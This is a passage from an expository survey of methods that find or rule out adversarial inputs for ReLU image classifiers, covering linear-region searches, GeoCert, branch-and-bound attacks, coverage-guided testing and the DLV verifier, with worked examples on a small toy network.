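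Bastani and colleagues also ran the method on a much larger network, the 23-layer network-in-network, which sorts the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Each image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. The network classified 91.31% of test images correctly, but the adversarial frequency was 61.5% and the severity was only 2.82. In one case, changing pixel values by at most 3 changed the network's label from "automobile" to "truck". One round of fine-tuning lowered the frequency to 59.6% and raised the severity to 3.88, while accuracy fell to 90.35%. They concluded that substantial improvement would need new techniques.

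The search can miss adversarial inputs, so it may underestimate their frequency. The 61.5% found on CIFAR-10 is already high enough to call the network fragile. The 5.03% for the fine-tuned LeNet is much harder to interpret, because the true figure could be far higher.

### Do adversarial inputs lie in the seed's region?

Bastani and colleagues justified the restriction by citing Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that linearity causes adversarial inputs. If it does, they reasoned, adversarial inputs are most likely to lie in the region where the network is exactly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues had also found that adversarial inputs form continuous stretches along the direction of the fast gradient sign method. But that pattern could also arise if the stretches crossed many region borders with little change in the network's slope.

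In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested whether an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. Their algorithm follows the straight line between two inputs through the network, layer by layer, and marks every point where a unit switches on or off. It often takes only seconds, even for networks with more than 60,000 units. They applied it to lines between images and misclassified versions made with the fast gradient sign method.

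The two ends lay in different regions, with many others between them. Lines towards adversarial inputs also tended to cross more regions than lines in random directions. For normally trained networks on one image dataset, the median line towards an adversarial input had 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues would still hold across several linear regions if the gradient stayed nearly constant. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. These differed by more than 250% on average, so the gradient at the original image was a poor predictor of the gradients further out.

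This is strong evidence against the assumption that a seed and its adversarial version usually share a region, but it does not directly test the linear program. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full radius, and a closer adversarial input might still lie in the seed's region. The input reached by following the gradient and the nearest adversarial input can be in different regions. In the example network, following the gradient from the seed leads to (0.1, 0.3) without leaving the top wedge, while the nearest adversarial input is in the right wedge.

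The 2016 experiments provide some direct evidence, because each time the linear program succeeded, it found an adversarial input in the seed's own region. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, asked the more basic question of whether the region contains inputs that the network assigns to a second class. For each of 1,000 test images and each of ten classes, they searched the image's region for the input with the highest predicted probability of that class, then checked whether the network assigned the input to that class.

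They compared plain networks with networks trained using either batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They also tried two learning rates, which control the size of each training step, on MNIST. The average number of classes per region varied enormously:

| Dataset and learning rate | Plain network | Batch normalisation | Dropout |
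|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.001 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| MNIST, 0.0001 | 8.77 | 2.62 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 7.81 | 9.98 | 2.90 |

The two plain MNIST networks have the same design and almost the same accuracy, 97.8% and 98.0%. At the higher learning rate, regions contain an average of 1.12 classes, so at most about 12% of them contain a second class. For seeds in the other regions, the linear program would have no solution at any radius. At the lower rate, most regions contain nearly every class. These counts may be slightly low, because the network can still predict another class at the input where a given class is most probable.

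Inputs in the region that the network assigns to a second class may be far from the starting point. For the plain MNIST network with the lower learning rate, the furthest of the ten inputs found for each image was on average as far from it as if every pixel had changed by about 43% of its range. However, Zhang and Wu searched for the most convincing member of each class, so the nearest member could be much closer.

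A weaker version of the linearity argument, which only requires networks to be close to linear, has better support. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that deep networks with random weights have adversarial inputs because the functions they compute are close to linear, although the gradient can change abruptly at region borders. How close trained networks are to linear depends on how they were trained. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) measured how far the outputs of the last hidden layer departed from a linear prediction as the input moved away from an image. Networks trained on adversarial images stayed nearly linear up to about the radius used in training, well beyond the original region, while normally trained networks departed from the prediction much more. Near-linearity beyond the original region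 helps gradient attacks, which can cross region borders, but not the linear program, which has to stop at the first border.

### Region size and comparisons between networks

The size of the seed's region affects the measured frequency even when robustness stays the same. If a network's regions are small, the linear program searches little of the input space, and the measured frequency may be low for that reason alone. For the plain MNIST network with the higher learning rate, Zhang and Wu's counts imply that the measured frequency could hardly exceed 12%, however fragile the network was.

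Regions also tend to be larger in more robust networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines in networks trained to resist adversarial inputs. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) discuss earlier experiments in which the number of regions near the data dropped late in training while robustness rose. They also prove that the density of region borders near the data, averaged over small random shifts in the network's constants, sets an upper limit on how much the output varies there.

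The linear program can therefore search more of the area around the starting point in a robust network than in a fragile one. It tends to miss more of the fragile network's adversarial inputs, which makes the two networks look more similar in robustness than they are. Comparisons between networks should therefore also use a search that can cross region borders.

### Bounds on robustness from one region

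The seed's region can also provide a lower bound on the pointwise robustness. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that if the linear program's answer is closer to the seed than the region's border is, that answer gives the exact distance to the nearest adversarial input. If the border is closer, there is no adversarial input within the distance to the border.

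The distance from the seed to the line where a unit switches is the absolute value of z at the seed divided by the sum of the absolute values of z's coefficients. In the example network, this is 1/2 = 0.5 for h1 and 0.2/2 = 0.1 for h2. The square of radius 0.1 around the seed therefore lies in the top wedge. The linear program's solution shows that this wedge contains no adversarial input closer to the seed than 0.3, so the square contains none. The pointwise robustness must lie between 0.1 and 0.3, which is consistent with the true value of 0.175.

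By the same calculation, the pointwise robustness at the seed (0.1, 0.5) is exactly 0.1. The margin is 0.2, and the linear program returns (0, 0.4) at distance 0.1. The nearest border is at distance 0.2, so every input closer than (0, 0.4) lies in the region the program searched. With more than two classes, these conclusions require a linear program for every rival label, so trying only the runner-up is no longer a safe shortcut.

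The lower bound is weak when the seed is close to a border, as it often is in a network with many small regions. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* proposes training networks to have larger regions and more distant class boundaries. This training increased the robustness that two separate verification methods could prove.

The linear program also remains useful as one step in a wider search. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, solve the same kind of problem first in the seed's region, because that region sometimes contains the nearest adversarial input, and then in other regions.

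## Searching across many linear regions

A linear program can find the nearest adversarial input in any linear region, not only the seed's. Solving one for every region and keeping the smallest distance would give the exact pointwise robustness. The example network needs only four programs:

| Wedge | Nearest input with a margin of zero or less | Distance from the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.3 |
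| Right | (0.575, 0.425) | 0.175 |
| Bottom | (0, 0) | 0.6 |
| Left | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 |

Crossing the boundary x1 = x2 reduces the distance from 0.3 to 0.175. But even a network with forty units can have more than a million regions, so a practical method has to choose which ones to search.

### Random moves between regions

Croce and Hein choose regions at random, but close to the best adversarial inputs found so far. Their attack has four steps:

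1. Take an adversarial input from DeepFool, a fast gradient-based attack, and move it straight towards the seed until two labels tie.
2. Solve the program in the seed's own region, and keep whichever input is closer.
3. Pick random points near the best inputs so far, note which units are active at each point, and solve the program in each new region.
4. Repeat with smaller random moves.

The attack keeps ten inputs, some up to 1.5 times as far away as the best one, so that it doesn't settle too early in one area. With the published settings, it searches at most 1,531 regions per image.

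Croce and Hein chose to move at random rather than to a neighbouring region because the solution in one region usually lies where several borders meet, and the number of regions that touch such a point grows roughly exponentially with the number of borders.

In the example network, suppose the search has found (0.1, 0.3) and then picks the random point (0.3, 0.2). This point is 0.4 from the seed, farther than (0.1, 0.3), but it lies in the right wedge. The linear program for that wedge returns (0.575, 0.425), at distance 0.175. The random point only has to land in a good region, because the solver finds the best input there.

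Croce and Hein measured Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Minimising it over a linear region is a quadratic program (QP), which has the same kind of inequalities as a linear program but minimises a sum of squares. QPs of this kind are also easy to solve.

The region search was compared with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label. On two networks with 50 and 65 hidden units, an exact solver found the true minimum for 50 images. The region search matched this minimum every time, in about two seconds per image or less, while the exact solver took more than 1,000 seconds. The Carlini–Wagner distances were 3% and 7% too long on average, and about 45% too long in the worst cases.

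On 18 larger networks with up to 10,240 units, the Carlini–Wagner distances were longer on average than the region search's in 16 cases, by 1.3% to 9.0%. But more runs could sometimes improve the region search's results. On one network, Croce and Hein ran the region search six more times on the 79 images where the Carlini–Wagner attack had clearly done better, starting each run from the previous result. The region search then did better on 24 of them.

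In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) made the search about a thousand times faster by writing a QP solver for graphics processors. The solver computes a rising lower bound on the distance within a region, and stops searching the region once that bound exceeds the best distance found so far. The attack also records which regions it has searched, and starts from training images of other classes instead of using DeepFool. It ran on a network with 2.9 million units, although it checked only 400 or 500 regions from each starting point.

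The largest gain was on a handwritten-digit network trained with PGD to resist L-infinity changes. The table gives the share of 500 test images that the network still classified correctly after each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Largest Euclidean change | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 steps | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
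| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |

Such a large gap is unusual. On colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the region search was never more than 1.4 percentage points behind the best attack, but the Carlini–Wagner attack did slightly better on average. The region search was also slower, taking 150 hours for 500 of these photographs on one graphics processor, compared with 55 hours for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 18 hours for PGD at a single radius. The region search is most useful for checking a network whose apparent robustness might come from misleading gradients.

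### Expanding outward from the seed

A random search gives only an upper bound on the pointwise robustness, however many regions it covers. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, a program that visits regions in an order that also gives a lower bound. GeoCert moves outward from the seed through the flat sides, or facets, of the regions. Some facets border another region, and others lie on the decision boundary, where two labels tie.

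GeoCert keeps a queue of facets, sorted by their distance from the seed, and proceeds as follows:

1. Add every facet of the seed's region to the queue.
2. Remove the nearest facet.
3. If it lies on the decision boundary, stop and return its distance.
4. Otherwise, cross it into the next region, add that region's facets, and go back to step 2.

This works because a straight line from the seed to an adversarial input crosses every border between them at a point closer to the seed than the adversarial input is. When a piece of the decision boundary reaches the front of the queue, GeoCert has therefore already explored every region that could contain a closer adversarial input. Jordan and colleagues prove that neighbouring regions always share whole facets, so each facet leads to at most one new region. Except in rare degenerate networks, crossing a facet switches exactly one unit.

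In the example network, GeoCert starts by adding two facets of the seed's region to the queue: the border x1 = x2 at distance 0.1, and the decision boundary in the top wedge at distance 0.3. The border is nearer, so GeoCert crosses it and finds the decision boundary in the right wedge at distance 0.175. This is now the nearest facet in the queue, so GeoCert returns 0.175 as the exact pointwise robustness. If GeoCert had stopped before crossing the border, it would still have proved a lower bound of 0.1 and found an upper bound of 0.3.

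A limit on how fast the margin can fall makes the search faster. In the example network, moving every input by d never lowers the margin by more than 8d. The margin at the seed is 0.6, so there is no adversarial input within 0.6/8 = 0.075, and GeoCert can report this bound before it explores any regions. It can also sort the queue by the distance to each border plus the least further distance that could bring the margin to zero. The nearest point on the border x1 = x2 is (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is still 0.6, so the border's score rises from 0.1 to 0.175. Borders where the margin is still large move back in the queue, and GeoCert may never have to cross them.

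The search time depends on the number of regions closer than the nearest adversarial input. Each region can have as many facets as the network has hidden units, and finding the distance to a facet requires solving a linear or quadratic program. GeoCert skips facets that are farther away than an adversarial input it has already found. Even so, Jordan and colleagues ran it to completion only on very small networks. With 40 hidden units and L-infinity distance, it took an average of 4.0 seconds per image, while a MILP solver found the same distances in 0.7 seconds.

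GeoCert's advantage is that it can still report a lower bound when time runs out. On a network with 60 hidden units and a limit of five minutes per image, its lower bounds for five randomly chosen images were 3% to 28% higher than those of Fast-Lip, a quick method that bounds the network's slope. They were also higher than the MILP solver's, but that comparison is less informative because the solver tested only the distances 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not have proved a bound between them.

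The exact distances also show how much a gradient attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial input. In Jordan and colleagues' comparison on handwritten digits, the nearest adversarial inputs were on average 31.6% closer than those the Carlini–Wagner attack found.

### Branch and bound as an attack

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents BaB-Attack, a program that rules out many regions at once. It fixes some units as active or inactive and leaves the others open, which selects a group of regions. A relaxation then gives a lower bound on the margin in that group. If the bound is positive, the group contains no adversarial input, and the program discards the group. Otherwise, the program splits the group by fixing more units.

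In the example network at radius 0.2, bounding h1 and h2 separately gives a lower bound of −0.6, so an adversarial input may exist. The program can split on h2:

- If h2 is inactive, the margin is at least 0.6 − 0 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the program discards this case.
- If h2 is active, only the right wedge remains, because h1 is active throughout the square. A linear program finds the lowest margin there, −0.2 at (0.6, 0.4).

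The split immediately eliminates the top wedge, where the one-step gradient attack gets stuck.

Verifiers use the same kind of splitting to prove properties, but they usually split the group with the worst bound first. This produces a wide, shallow search, while an attack has to fix enough units to reach an actual input. BaB-Attack therefore splits several levels at a time. It then randomly selects a limited number of groups, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and splits them again. Graphics processors can bound thousands of groups in parallel.

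The program also uses near misses, which are inputs where a gradient attack brought the margin close to zero without changing the label. If a unit is in the same state, active or inactive, at nearly all the near misses, the program fixes it in that state when it searches a promising group. It also searches around individual near misses by fixing most units in their state at that input, leaving free those whose state varies across the near misses, and passing the much smaller problem to a MILP solver.

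Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack only on images that remained undecided after strong conventional attacks, including PGD with 500 restarts, and a state-of-the-art verifier. There were 3,200 such images across six networks. BaB-Attack found adversarial inputs for 88 of them, compared with 56 for a MILP solver with the same one-hour limit. The best of six other attacks, a random search called Square, found seven.

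Searching around near misses helped much more on one network than on another. Zhang and colleagues tested each part of the program separately on two handwritten-digit networks. On the first, splitting alone broke 16 images and the full program broke 20. On the second, splitting alone broke only 6 of 616 undecided images. Adding the search around near misses raised this to 31, and the full program broke 32. Gradient attacks are therefore still useful when they fail, because a solver can search around the near misses they find.

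BaB-Attack added less than 1% to the 13,430 images for which conventional attacks had already found adversarial inputs on these networks. It often takes minutes on an image that a gradient attack would process in seconds, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it only for images that faster attacks cannot break. It left 3,112 images undecided. With backtracking, it could in theory search every region to prove robustness, but this would usually take far too long.

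Zhang and colleagues report in their conference slides that they have added the attack to the verifier α,β-CROWN. Researchers are still studying how best to order the branches, for example in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025).

### Generating tests by switching one unit

Linear programs can also generate tests that make a network behave in new ways, whether or not the label changes. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) adapts a method from software testing. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". The tester runs a program on a concrete input, picks a path that the run did not take, and uses a solver to find an input that would take it. In a ReLU network, the pattern of active and inactive units serves as the path.

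The tester first chooses a coverage criterion, which is a list of things that the tests should make the network do. The simplest is neuron coverage, the share of hidden units that at least one test activates. Sun and colleagues' program, DeepConcolic, then works through the units that no test has activated:

1. Run the existing tests and find the test and unit for which the unit is closest to activating.
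2. Write a linear program that keeps every unit in the earlier layers as it is for that test, but requires the chosen unit to be active. Leave the later layers free, because they cannot affect it.
3. Solve for the closest input that meets these conditions.
4. Add this input to the tests if it is close enough to an image whose label is known.

At the end, DeepConcolic compares the network's label for each new test with its label for the nearest known image. If the labels differ, the test is an adversarial input.

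Starting from one image, DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage on a handwritten-digit network when it limited L-infinity distance. DeepXplore, an earlier tool that uses gradients, reached 81% to 83% but finished in seconds. Of the tests that DeepConcolic generated for neuron coverage on this network, 13.9% were adversarial inputs, with changes of up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. On CIFAR-10, the share was 0.8%. Sun and colleagues did not compare DeepConcolic with an ordinary gradient attack, so the results do not show whether it is better at finding adversarial inputs.

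In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) proposed stricter criteria. One of these, sign-sign coverage, requires two tests for each pair of units in neighbouring layers. Between the two tests, both units must switch on or off while no other unit in the earlier layer does. This shows that the first unit can affect the second on its own. They proved that tests with full sign-sign coverage also have full neuron coverage. Yet in the DeepConcolic experiments, only 0.02% of the tests for sign-sign coverage on handwritten digits were adversarial inputs. The comparison is rough, because those tests covered only some of the units and started from 1,000 images.

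### The dispute over coverage

The example network shows that tests can achieve high coverage without revealing a fault. The seed activates h1 but not h2, so the linear program finds the nearest input where x1 exceeds x2, which activates h2. The program does not require the rival class to win, and its solution is a point just past (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is still about 0.6 and the label is correct. The seed and this point together activate both units, so neuron coverage is 100%. At radius 0.2, they also cover both linear regions in the square, but neither reveals the adversarial input at (0.6, 0.4).

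Experiments on larger networks raise the same doubt. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites earlier experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% neuron coverage, and reports that faults can remain after coverage is complete. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared coverage with the share of adversarial inputs in each test set. Across 200 sets of 1,000 images on one CIFAR-10 network, the correlation for sign-sign coverage was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage. Five other criteria showed no moderate or strong positive correlation. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) counted faults instead and also concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

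These correlations show that a coverage score is a poor predictor of how many faults a set of tests reveals. They don't directly show whether trying to raise coverage helps a tool find faults it would otherwise miss. A fairer test would run a coverage-guided search and a gradient attack for the same amount of time and count the distinct faults each one found.

Xie (2022), in *NPC*, accepts the missing correlation but attributes part of the problem to existing criteria that have no known connection to how the network reaches its decisions. Xie proposes neuron path coverage, which works out a decision structure for the network and then measures how many of its paths the tests follow. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) makes the more modest claim that coverage helps developers understand and debug a network. This is easier to accept, since a list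 of units that no test has activated is useful even if it does not predict faults.

Recent work has not settled the dispute. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, finds that concolic methods still concentrate on which units are active, and argues that this describes a network's behaviour too superficially. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) examines NLC, a newer criterion based on the distribution of each layer's outputs, and argues that it is not a coverage criterion because its score has no upper limit, so no set of tests can be complete.

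Computation time also makes the stricter criteria hard to use. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that the time to measure sign-sign coverage grows roughly with the square of the number of tests, and leaves both that criterion and neuron path coverage out of its experiments.

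## Layer-by-layer search with an SMT solver

A search can lay a grid over part of the input space and check the label at every grid point, instead of following linear regions. In 2016, Huang and colleagues published a method of this kind that works through the network one layer at a time. If the search finds no change of label on the grid in one layer, it continues with a new grid in the next. Their program, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), uses the SMT solver Z3 to choose the grids and to turn points in hidden layers back into inputs. Z3 never receives the whole network at once, so DLV could run on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. At that time, Katz and colleagues had demonstrated their whole-network solver, Reluplex, on networks with 300 ReLU units.

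### Manipulations and ladders

The seed gives one point in each layer, made up of the outputs of all the layer's units. In the input layer, this point is the seed itself. DLV defines a region around a layer's point by choosing some of the layer's units and letting the output of each vary by up to m steps of size s in either direction.

A manipulation moves a point one step by raising, lowering or leaving alone each chosen unit, and it must change at least one. Two units therefore allow 3² − 1 = 8 manipulations. Applying one manipulation after another produces a chain of points, which Huang and colleagues call a ladder. The ladder ends when the next step would leave the region. The search has to try every available manipulation from every point it reaches, so the ladders form a tree with the seed at its root. The boxes between neighbouring points must also cover the whole region.

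The network is "safe with respect to the manipulations" if the label does not change along any ladder. This is weaker than true safety, which requires every point in the region, including those between steps, to have the seed's label.

In the example network at radius 0.2, steps of 0.2 from the seed reach nine inputs, with these margins:

| | x1 = 0.2 | x1 = 0.4 | x1 = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
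| x2 = 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| x2 = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The label changes at only one of them, the adversarial input (0.6, 0.4).

### When a safe grid means a safe region

Huang and colleagues prove that a network that is safe throughout the region is also safe with respect to any manipulations (Theorem 1), because every point on a ladder lies in the region. The converse (Theorem 2) holds only if the manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal if it cannot be split into two smaller moves that meet at a point whose label differs from the labels at both ends.

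A large step in the example network can fail this condition. Suppose x1 rises by 1, from (−0.2, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.4). The margin is −0.2 at the start and −0.8 at the end, so the network picks the second class at both points. Halfway, at (0.3, 0.4), the margin is 0.3 and the network picks the first class. A search that took this step would miss both label changes.

Around the seed (0.4, 0.6), the grid cannot fail in this way because the inputs with a positive margin form a convex set. The grid includes all four corners of the square, and if they have the right label, so does every point inside it. In larger networks, the set of inputs with a positive margin may not be convex.

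Pixel values in digital images are whole numbers, so the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1. Checking every image on a grid with steps of 1 would therefore prove safety, because no images lie between the grid points. But if each of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit can stay the same or change by 1 in either direction, there are 3^784 images to check, or about 10^374. Huang and colleagues accept that an exhaustive search in unit steps is impractical.

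### Moving to the next layer

DLV refines its search by going deeper into the network instead of shrinking the steps in the input layer. The user can start it at any layer, and it then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a region around the seed's point in the current layer.
2. Choose the manipulations for that region.
3. Check the labels along the ladders.
4. If a label changes, find an input that produces it and stop. Otherwise, report that the layer is safe with respect to the manipulations and go on to the next layer.

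Two conditions link each layer to the one before. The new region must be large enough that mapping it back covers the old region, and a chain of new manipulations must be able to reproduce each old manipulation. Theorem 3 shows that if the new manipulations refine the old ones in this way, safety under the deeper layer's manipulations implies safety under the earlier layer's. The deeper search therefore catches every label change that the earlier grid would have caught, and it may catch more.

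Proving that the original input region is safe still requires the manipulations to be minimal in some layer. Safety in that layer then implies safety in the input region. Huang and colleagues note that checking whether a set of manipulations is minimal is generally intractable because of the size of deep networks.

In Huang and colleagues' nine-point example, a small network decides whether a point lies above or below a curve in the plane. The network has three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and classifies more than 99% of points correctly. The seed is (3.59, 1.11), and each coordinate may change by 1. With steps of 1, the curve crosses the square but passes between the nine grid points, so DLV reports the input layer safe with respect to these manipulations.

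DLV then moves to the first hidden layer, where it selects two of the 20 units and lets their outputs vary by 3.6 and 3.52. When mapped back to the plane, the new grid points fall in different places from the input-layer points, and one lies on the other side of the curve. The steps in the input layer were therefore not minimal. If the hidden-layer grid had also had no point across the curve, DLV would have reported that layer safe too, and only a search in a later layer could have corrected the error.

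### What Z3 has to decide

When DLV enters a new layer, it first needs a region large enough that every point in the old region has a point in the new one that maps back to it. DLV uses Z3 to check whether a candidate region meets this condition. If it doesn't, DLV enlarges the candidate and checks again.

Choosing the step sizes requires a harder query. For every point in the old region and every old manipulation, Z3 must determine whether some chain of at most h new manipulations leads to the same result. DLV adjusts h and the step sizes until the answer is yes. Huang and colleagues found that requiring exact results made the steps so small that the search took too much computation.

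In the example network, raising x1 from 0.35 to 0.55 while x2 stays at 0.5 raises h2 from 0 to 0.05. From other starting points, the same change in x1 raises h2 by other amounts, so no single step size can reproduce all these increases. DLV therefore accepts a chain if the target lies in the box between its last two points and those points are at most ε apart. Theorem 3 assumes exact reproduction, so it does not cover this looser condition.

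Z3 also maps hidden points back to inputs. It searches for outputs of the previous layer that produce the point and lie in that layer's region, and repeats this until it reaches the input layer. Several inputs may produce the same hidden point, but DLV needs only one, because the later layers compute the same output for all of them. DLV then runs the network on that input to get its label. If Z3 finds no input, DLV discards the point. The procedure also works with activations other than ReLU. For sigmoid units, which map their input smoothly into the range from 0 to 1, DLV calculates the inverse directly.

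In the example network, the seed's point in the hidden layer is h1 = 1, h2 = 0. Inputs within radius 0.2 give values of h1 from 0.6 to 1.4 and values of h2 from 0 to 0.2. With steps of 0.2, the grid has ten points. The five with h2 = 0 all have a positive margin. The other five are:

| Hidden point (h1, h2) | Margin | Input that produces it | Within radius 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | −0.6 | (0.4, 0.2) | No |
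| (0.8, 0.2) | −0.4 | (0.5, 0.3) | No |
| (1.0, 0.2) | −0.2 | (0.6, 0.4) | Yes |
| (1.2, 0.2) | 0 | (0.7, 0.5) | No |
| (1.4, 0.2) | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.6) | No |

The hidden region is the same relaxation as bounding h1 and h2 separately, so its lowest margin is again −0.6. Three points have a negative margin, but only one comes from an input in the square. Mapping back to the input removes the two false alarms and leaves (0.6, 0.4).

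### Shortcuts in the program

Even with large steps, DLV cannot search every unit of a large layer. In the first layer it examines, it selects a limited number of units with outputs furthest from the layer's average. Huang and colleagues reason that extreme outputs represent more explicit knowledge, so changing them is more likely to change the label. For each selected unit, DLV then picks the unit with the most extreme output among those in the next layer that depend on it.

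DLV also divides the selected units into small groups called features, which it assumes are independent. If 150 units can each take three values, there are 3^150 combinations, or about 4 × 10^71. Dividing the units into 30 features of five reduces the number to check to 30 × 3^5 = 7,290. The program can work through the features in one fixed order, which Huang and colleagues call single-path search, or try many orders, which they call multi-path search.

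In the example network at radius 0.2, the search can miss an adversarial input that depends on a unit it ignores, as Goodfellow and Papernot warned. If DLV may select only one of the two inputs, its rule does not favour either, because their values at the seed, 0.4 and 0.6, are equally far from their average.

- If only x1 changes, the margin is x1 + 0.2, which is at least 0.4.
- If only x2 changes, the margin is x2, which is also at least 0.4.

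The label never changes in either case, but it does change at (0.6, 0.4), where both inputs are different. The program cannot find this point by taking smaller steps, because the point lies outside the part of the region that it searches.

The assumption of independent features can fail on the same input. If x1 and x2 are separate features and the program varies each one alone from the seed, it checks five of the nine grid points, all of which have the right label. A search that keeps its change to x1 while it varies x2 will find the adversarial input only if it keeps x1 = 0.6.

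Katz and colleagues also object that, even when the program includes every unit, a "safe" result depends on the assumption that the finite set of points correctly represents the infinite region. Irregularities between the points could go undetected. Huang and colleagues reply that the benefits of handling continuous regions directly are not yet clear, because earlier work argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial inputs.

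This reply has some merit, because if the margin were linear inside each box of the grid, its lowest value would be at a corner, and the grid would miss nothing in the units it covers. But Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that linearity often fails between an image and its adversarial version. Near-linearity would have to be checked for each network, which DLV does not do.

### Results on image classifiers

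Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In all the image experiments, each selected unit could change by one step of size 1.

| Dataset | Starting layer | Most units changed | Time to find an adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | First hidden layer | 150 | Up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | First hidden layer | 500 | Seconds to 20 minutes |
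| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | First hidden layer | 1,000 | Seconds to about 20 minutes |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | Second hidden layer | 20,000 | Not reported |

The first hidden layer of the MNIST network has 21,632 units, so DLV could change at most 0.7% of them. For most images, the label changed after DLV altered fewer than 100 units, and sometimes fewer than 30. When Huang and colleagues limited it to 40 units, DLV could search all the way to the output layer and report every layer safe with respect to the manipulations. This result does not cover changes to larger sets of units.

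DLV's verdict can depend on how many units it is allowed to change. It judged one CIFAR-10 image safe as this limit rose from 25 units, until the limit reached 145 and the network labelled the altered image a truck. Huang and colleagues also report that people could recognise the changes to the CIFAR-10 images, even though the network mislabelled the results.

DLV took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the traffic sign network classified it as a speed limit of 30, with 79% confidence. It took only seconds to make the network classify a speed limit of 80 as a limit of 30, with 99% confidence.

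The ImageNet experiment used VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and 3,211,264 units in its second layer. DLV changed the label of one street sign to "bird house" by altering 6,346 of these units, or 0.2%. It reported another street sign safe after searching with 20,000 units, which left out more than 99% of the layer.

### The comparison with two attacks

Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two gradient-based attacks, the fast gradient sign method (with radius ε) and the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), on 500 MNIST images. JSMA estimates how much each pixel affects the score of a chosen wrong label and changes the most influential pixels first. DLV used single-path search from the first hidden layer. The distances are averages over the successful attacks. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels and L2 is the Euclidean distance, both on a normalised scale.

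| Method | Setting | Success rate | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Fast gradient sign | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Fast gradient sign | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| DLV | 75 units | 52.3% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| DLV | 150 units | 79% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| DLV | 450 units | 98% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| JSMA | change of 0.1 per step | 92% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
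| JSMA | change of 0.4 per step | 99% | 0.02 | 0.11 |

At their highest settings, all three methods succeeded on nearly every image, but JSMA made the smallest changes. DLV took one to two minutes per image. JSMA took about ten minutes, but it searched for all ten classes, so Huang and colleagues consider the two similar in speed. The fast gradient sign method was much faster than both.

The results for DLV also support Goodfellow and Papernot's objection. DLV found no adversarial input for 47.7% of the images with 75 units, but this fell to 2% with 450 units. So at least 45.7% of the images had an adversarial input that the smaller search missed. A failed search with 75 units was weak evidence of robustness on this network, and the experiment gives no reason to expect any particular number of units to be enough on other networks.

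DLV did better as an attack when it could try many paths. On one image of a 7, both JSMA and DLV's multi-path search in the input layer made the network misclassify the image as a 3, but DLV's image was slightly closer to the original, with an L2 distance of 0.14 compared with 0.17 for JSMA. One image is not much evidence, but the technique behind this search became the basis of DLV's successors.

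### Tree search and games

The multi-path search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It builds a tree of possible moves, plays random continuations from new positions, and returns more often to the branches that have given the best results.

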